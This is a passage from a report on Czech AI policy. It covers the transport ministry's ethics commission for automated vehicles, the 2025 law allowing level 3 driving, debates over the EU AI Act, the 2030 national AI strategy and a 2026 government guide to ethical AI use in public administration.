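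After the conference, the commission's new vice-chairman, Pavel Řezáč, named two possible next topics: delivery vehicles' encounters with people and the ethics of introducing more highly automated cars on Czech roads. Centrum dopravního výzkumu's press release *Etická komise Ministerstva dopravy pro autonomní vozidla oslavila pět let úspěšné činnosti* (2025) reports his comments and the ministry's promise to keep supporting the commission. In *Ethics Commission for the Assessment of Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the OECD also describes the commission as active and expects it to update its guidelines.

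The commission had twelve members in the second half of 2025, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Přehled poradců, poradních orgánů a jejich členů*, a list of advisers whose work is not publicly funded. Černý is listed first, and Novotný, Wiedermann and Kolaříková also appear, so at least four members had links to the centre. Hříbek and both Doležals had left.

### Czech law on automated driving

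Since 1 January 2026, Czech law has allowed cars with level 3 automation on public roads. Automation levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. A level 3 car can do all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway. During that time, the driver need not watch the traffic or hold the wheel, but must take over when the car signals them to, as epravo.cz's *Vozidla s autonomním řízením úrovně 3 v Česku od 1. 1. 2026* explains. The person who switches on the system is still legally the driver.

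The change came through Act No. 130/2025, which the president signed on 24 April 2025, according to AutoSAP's *Czech Republic paves the way for autonomous driving* (2025). The act does not allow driverless cars. Kinstellar's *Czech Republic opens the door to Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the regulation relatively minimal and notes that a person must remain present and ready to take control. The ministry has proposed further work on rules for fully automated vehicles.

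It is hard to show that the commission influenced the act. In its progress report, the ministry says that ethics became part of its strategic and legislative work on automated vehicles, which gives the commission some general credit. But its account of how it prepared the act mentions only an analysis from 2022 and cooperation with the car industry and the police. In the Ministry of Transport's *Amendment of the autonomous vehicles act*, an official adds insurers to the groups consulted but does not mention the commission either.

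The act revises the driver's duties, as the commission requested, but others had the same idea earlier. The commission itself mentions a Czech proposal from 2018, modelled on German law, that never reached the formal stage. Allowing level 3 cars on Czech roads would have required this change anyway.

The act is hard to reconcile with the commission's advice on one point. The sixth technical recommendation is that drivers should stay involved in driving except while the system can handle every situation with complete reliability. The commission also wanted control to return to the driver gradually. A level 3 driver may stop watching the road and then have to take over when the system reaches its limits, the kind of sudden return to driving that worried the commission.

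Recovering money from the manufacturer of a faulty automated system is still difficult, according to the website danovky.cz, because existing product liability rules take little account of software that changes after the sale. A new EU directive, due to become part of Czech law by December 2026, makes it harder for manufacturers to escape liability for such defects.

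## The AI Act and later Czech AI policy, 2020 to 2026

### The AI Observatory and Forum

The Office of the Government, the Ministry of Industry and Trade and the Institute of State and Law launched the AI Observatory and Forum on 10 February 2020. It was the expert platform planned in the 2019 strategy. Krausová, a legal scholar at the Institute, organised the platform's work. In *Czech Republic's AI Observatory and Forum*, she traces the idea to the 2018 study for the Office of the Government, whose legal part she had co-written.

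The Observatory had four tasks: to find legal obstacles to AI research and use and suggest how to remove them, to write legal and ethical recommendations, to give the public a place for debate, and to involve Czechia in international discussions on AI and data. The government described the Observatory's core as a team of independent experts. Companies, universities and non-profit groups could pass on ideas through the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry, an employers' association. Milena Hrdinková, then state secretary for European affairs, said the government would consult the experts about the EU's plans, according to the AI Observatory and Forum.

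By then the government had already told the European Commission what it wanted. The Czech government's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* (2019) is a "non-paper", an informal statement of a country's position. The AI Observatory and Forum summarises its three principles:

1. The EU should not overregulate at the start, so that research and development can go ahead.
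2. It should rely on self-regulation and soft law, meaning non-binding rules such as codes of conduct.
3. It should draw red lines across all sectors, to protect fundamental rights and give legal certainty.

The AI Act only partly matches this position. Its bans fit the third principle, but its detailed duties for high-risk systems go well beyond self-regulation.

Alžběta Solarczyk Krausová co-wrote the non-paper, according to her staff profile at the Institute of State and Law. She also chairs the Observatory, co-wrote the 2019 strategy and was the Czech expert in the 2021 negotiations on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. So a researcher from one of the founding institutes worked directly on Czech AI policy, but she is not on the Karel Čapek Center's membership list and her profile does not mention the centre.

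It is unclear whether any of the centre's members joined the Observatory's team. The government named only Krausová when it announced the launch. Novotný does not name the national AI ethics committee he belongs to, so it could be this team or another body.

The Observatory's public output was small. Its website has five posts, all from February 2020. They cover the launch, the non-paper, earlier Czech work on AI law, a European Parliament resolution on automated decisions, and the Commission's White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI. None deals with the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021. The experts may have advised officials privately. The OECD still listed the platform as active in *AI Observatory and Forum* (2025), although the Czech government's own contact point supplied the entry.

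### Arguments about the AI Act

Linda Kolaříková, an internal member of the Karel Čapek Center, spoke about the AI Act at a Prague workshop held by CETE-P and the consultancy PwC. CETE-P's *Regulation of AI is necessary for ethical reasons* describes her as a lawyer from the centre but does not present her remarks as the centre's agreed position.

Kolaříková wanted regulation based on principles and performance. Lawmakers would set general limits that could adapt to new technology, without telling companies exactly what to do. Such rules would stay useful longer than detailed ones, because a duty written for one kind of AI system may make little sense for the next. They would also be less predictable, since a company might learn only from a regulator's decision whether it had complied.

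Speakers at the workshop also complained that the act leaves much of the risk assessment to companies, which lets them avoid strict rules. Looser wording could make this worse unless regulators checked how the systems performed.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is an external member of the Karel Čapek Center but spoke at the workshop as a member of CETE-P. He had belonged to the High-Level Expert Group, which gave the Commission general recommendations for the future law. He thought the negotiations that followed were not fully transparent and lacked public and expert participation. He sees a "democratic deficit" in AI because a few people in technology companies hold so much power, including over how governments regulate it. He also doubted that anyone could predict the act's effects, since AI can develop unexpectedly after a law is passed.

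Coeckelbergh wanted the public to have more control over AI, while Kolaříková wanted companies to have more freedom in how they met the rules. Members of the centre can hold either position, which is a good reason not to attribute either one to the centre as a whole.

Other speakers defended the act. Christina Hitrova of PwC called it inevitable, because states have a duty to protect human rights and unregulated AI could put some of those rights at risk. Roman Neruda, from the Institute of Computer Science, explained that a model trained on data containing racist behaviour will reproduce that behaviour. His institute co-founded the centre, but he is not listed as a member.

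Czech industry groups put more weight on competitiveness. At the Observatory's launch, Milena Jabůrková, vice-president of the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, said that AI use would grow only if the law balanced consumer protection with innovation. The Confederation's *Joint Position on AI White Paper*, a statement from Central and Eastern European countries, calls for Europe to build up its own capabilities while continuing to work with technology leaders elsewhere. It also criticises the Commission for leaving machine translation out of the White Paper, even though the field has successful industrial companies.

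The Czech AI Association later asked the Commission to reconsider the complexity of the act's rules and how quickly it was introducing them. It pointed out that Czechia had led the calls for a delay, according to CIJ Europe's *Czech association warns U.S. AI strategy may undermine national tech sovereignty*. A delay gives companies time to prepare, but it would not meet Kolaříková's objection, because the rules would remain just as detailed.

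### Putting the act into effect

The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that each member state needs its own law on supervision and penalties under the AI Act. The Ministry of Industry and Trade chose what it calls a "minimalist" approach. According to Dostupný advokát's *The Czech draft law on artificial intelligence (AI)*, the draft law does not repeat the EU duties and adds only what the country needs to apply them. It mainly names the authorities and sets out their procedures, the penalties and the rules for the sandbox.

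Ministries and other bodies were still commenting on the draft in November 2025. The cabinet approved the bill a year later, but Parliament has not yet passed it, so some EU duties already apply in Czechia without the national law meant to enforce them.

A minimalist law leaves little room for the binding national guidelines that the centre proposed in its ethics paper. Czech ethicists have more scope to contribute to voluntary codes, training and advice to officials, which have a larger place in the 2030 strategy.

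### Ethics in the 2030 strategy

The government reviewed the 2019 strategy at the turn of 2022 and 2023. Of its 177 goals, 49 had been met, 93 were in progress and 35 had not been carried out, according to the Czech government's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*. Law and ethics, the area where the centre had most to offer, had more unmet goals than any other.

The AI Committee was responsible for the new strategy, and a working group of officials, academics, companies and non-governmental organisations helped to write it. A public consultation in the summer of 2023 drew 517 responses. The government describes the respondents only by sector, so it is unclear whether any members of the centre responded.

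The new strategy differs from the old one in three main ways on ethics.

The 2030 strategy, unlike the old one, has a section of general principles, under which AI should be fair, transparent and unbiased, and people should be able to explain its results where possible. The section also covers security, inclusion and the environment.

On human rights, the new strategy partly addresses the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's criticism of the old one. It treats rights as a legal minimum that the state must guarantee, and ethics as a philosophical guide to making decisions. The Czech government warns that ethical approaches differ, so everyone involved may think they are acting ethically while people's rights go unprotected. It also wants policymakers to take account of comments from marginalised groups.

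This is a fair warning about the kind of ethics the centre practises. A company could adopt the five principles in the ethics paper, weigh them in its own favour and still violate someone's rights. But the law does not settle every question either. A hospital with one surgical robot may have several lawful ways to choose among its patients, and it still needs a reason to prefer one way over the others.

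With the AI Act in place, the strategy's chapter on law and ethics aims for a predictable legal framework, well-staffed supervisors and useful soft law. The government plans to help companies share their experience with ethical codes, work with them on voluntary codes for different sectors, and advise public bodies on ethics and human rights. The 2019 strategy also included codes for individual industries, but had no binding EU law to build on.

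The strategy does not list the Karel Čapek Center in its survey of Czech AI organisations, among the bodies responsible for law and ethics, or on the AI Committee. The Center's founding institutes are more visible. The Institute of State and Law, the Institute of Computer Science and the Observatory are permanent non-voting guests of the committee, and the Academy of Sciences is a full member.

This was a smaller role for the Institute of State and Law, which had co-led the chapter on law and ethics and held a seat on the committee. Two parts of the Office of the Government now lead the chapter, and the Observatory and the Academy are among more than twenty supporting bodies.

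### The Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics

CETE-P has given the Institute of Philosophy a larger role in the debate on AI policy. The institute set up CETE-P with EU money and brought in Coeckelbergh to lead the project. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, Czechia had no comparable research programme. The description does not mention the Karel Čapek Center, which was a looser arrangement among existing institutions.

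Hříbek, who belongs to both centres, heads the institute's department of applied philosophy and ethics, according to CETE-P's *Tomáš Hříbek*. At least two others belong to both: Coeckelbergh and Juraj Hvorecký, a philosopher of mind who also works on the ethics of technology and institutions. The Karel Čapek Center was CETE-P's partner for a lecture on AI governance by Christoph Lütge, a Munich professor of business ethics and an external member of the Čapek Center.

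On 22 April 2025 CETE-P held a round table on the national AI strategy. Its partners for the event were HumanAId, an Institute of Philosophy project on language models in government and civil society; the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank; and prg.ai, a Prague organisation that promotes AI. CETE-P does not mention the Karel Čapek Center in its account of the event.

Robert Praas of the Centre for European Policy Studies ranked Czechia 30th in the world on a combination of AI patents, leading research publications and private investment. Lenka Škrábalová of the Ministry of Industry and Trade then presented the strategy. Lukáš Kačena, at the time director of prg.ai and now the government's AI commissioner, thought the country lacked a broader economic strategy. He wanted Czechia to choose priorities and become a leading developer in some area of AI, not just a user.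 Kateřina Lesch, who worked on AI and data at the company EmbedIT, argued that the economy needed more basic digitalisation first.

The audience asked about dependence on American and Chinese technology and about sharing the benefits of automation. There was no time to discuss AI's effects on democracy or the environment, although the centre works on both. The event brought ethicists together with a senior official and a future AI commissioner, but CETE-P reports no resulting change to the strategy.

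### The 2026 guide for public administration

The Institute of Philosophy had a more direct role in Úřad vlády České republiky's *Etické a odpovědné využívání AI ve veřejné správě* (2026), a government guide to the ethical and responsible use of AI in public administration. Hvorecký was the only one of its nine authors from the institute, and he vouched for its content as expert guarantor. The other authors came from government bodies, Masaryk University and Legální kód. The civil service section of the Office of the Government managed the project.

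Hvorecký belongs to both the Karel Čapek Center and CETE-P, but the guide credits only the Institute of Philosophy.

The guide is based on principlism, an approach in which people in a field agree on several principles and do not derive everything from one supreme rule. It has seven principles:

| Principle | What officials should do |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Know where data go and keep personal data out of AI tools |
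| Transparency | Make clear what a person wrote and what AI contributed |
| Responsible use | Use AI only where it is allowed and suitable, and check the results |
| Fairness | Watch for bias from training data, even after telling a tool not to discriminate |
| Security | Use only tools recommended by their organisation or its IT staff |
| Human autonomy | Make the final decision themselves, not just approve what AI suggests |
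| Legality | Use approved tools and respect copyright |

The principles can conflict, and their meaning depends on the situation, so officials have to weigh them case by case without automatically putting one first. The guide gives the example of a conflict between transparency and privacy. If an official uses AI to compare a benefit application with earlier cases, the applicant has a right to know how AI affected the decision, but a full record could reveal other people's health problems. The official could reasonably balance the two by explaining what the tool did and why the official reached the decision, while leaving out the other applicants' details.

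The centre's ethics paper also relied on several principles without ranking them. The guide is easier to apply, partly because it settles some questions without weighing principles against each other. AI may never decide by itself whether to grant a benefit, issue a permit or impose a penalty, even to save time. The guide also treats legality as a precondition for public administration, so an official cannot trade it against convenience. In addition, the guide deals mainly with office work, where there is usually time to check a result, unlike in a self-driving car about to crash.

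The two texts also differ on transparency. The centre wanted people to understand AI systems at least in outline. The Úřad vlády České republiky says that understanding how a system works inside is often unrealistic, and asks mainly for clarity about who or what produced a result. That is a sensible minimum for a draft letter, but a decision about someone's rights needs more, so the guide also requires an official who can explain the decision and hear objections.

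Refusing to use AI can be an ethical choice too. If a safe and proven tool would shorten delays or prevent mistakes, citizens are worse off when an office ignores it. But the office may be right to refuse if it has no evidence of a benefit, if it cannot run the tool safely or if the law is unclear. The guide is not binding, so each office has to make that judgement for itself.
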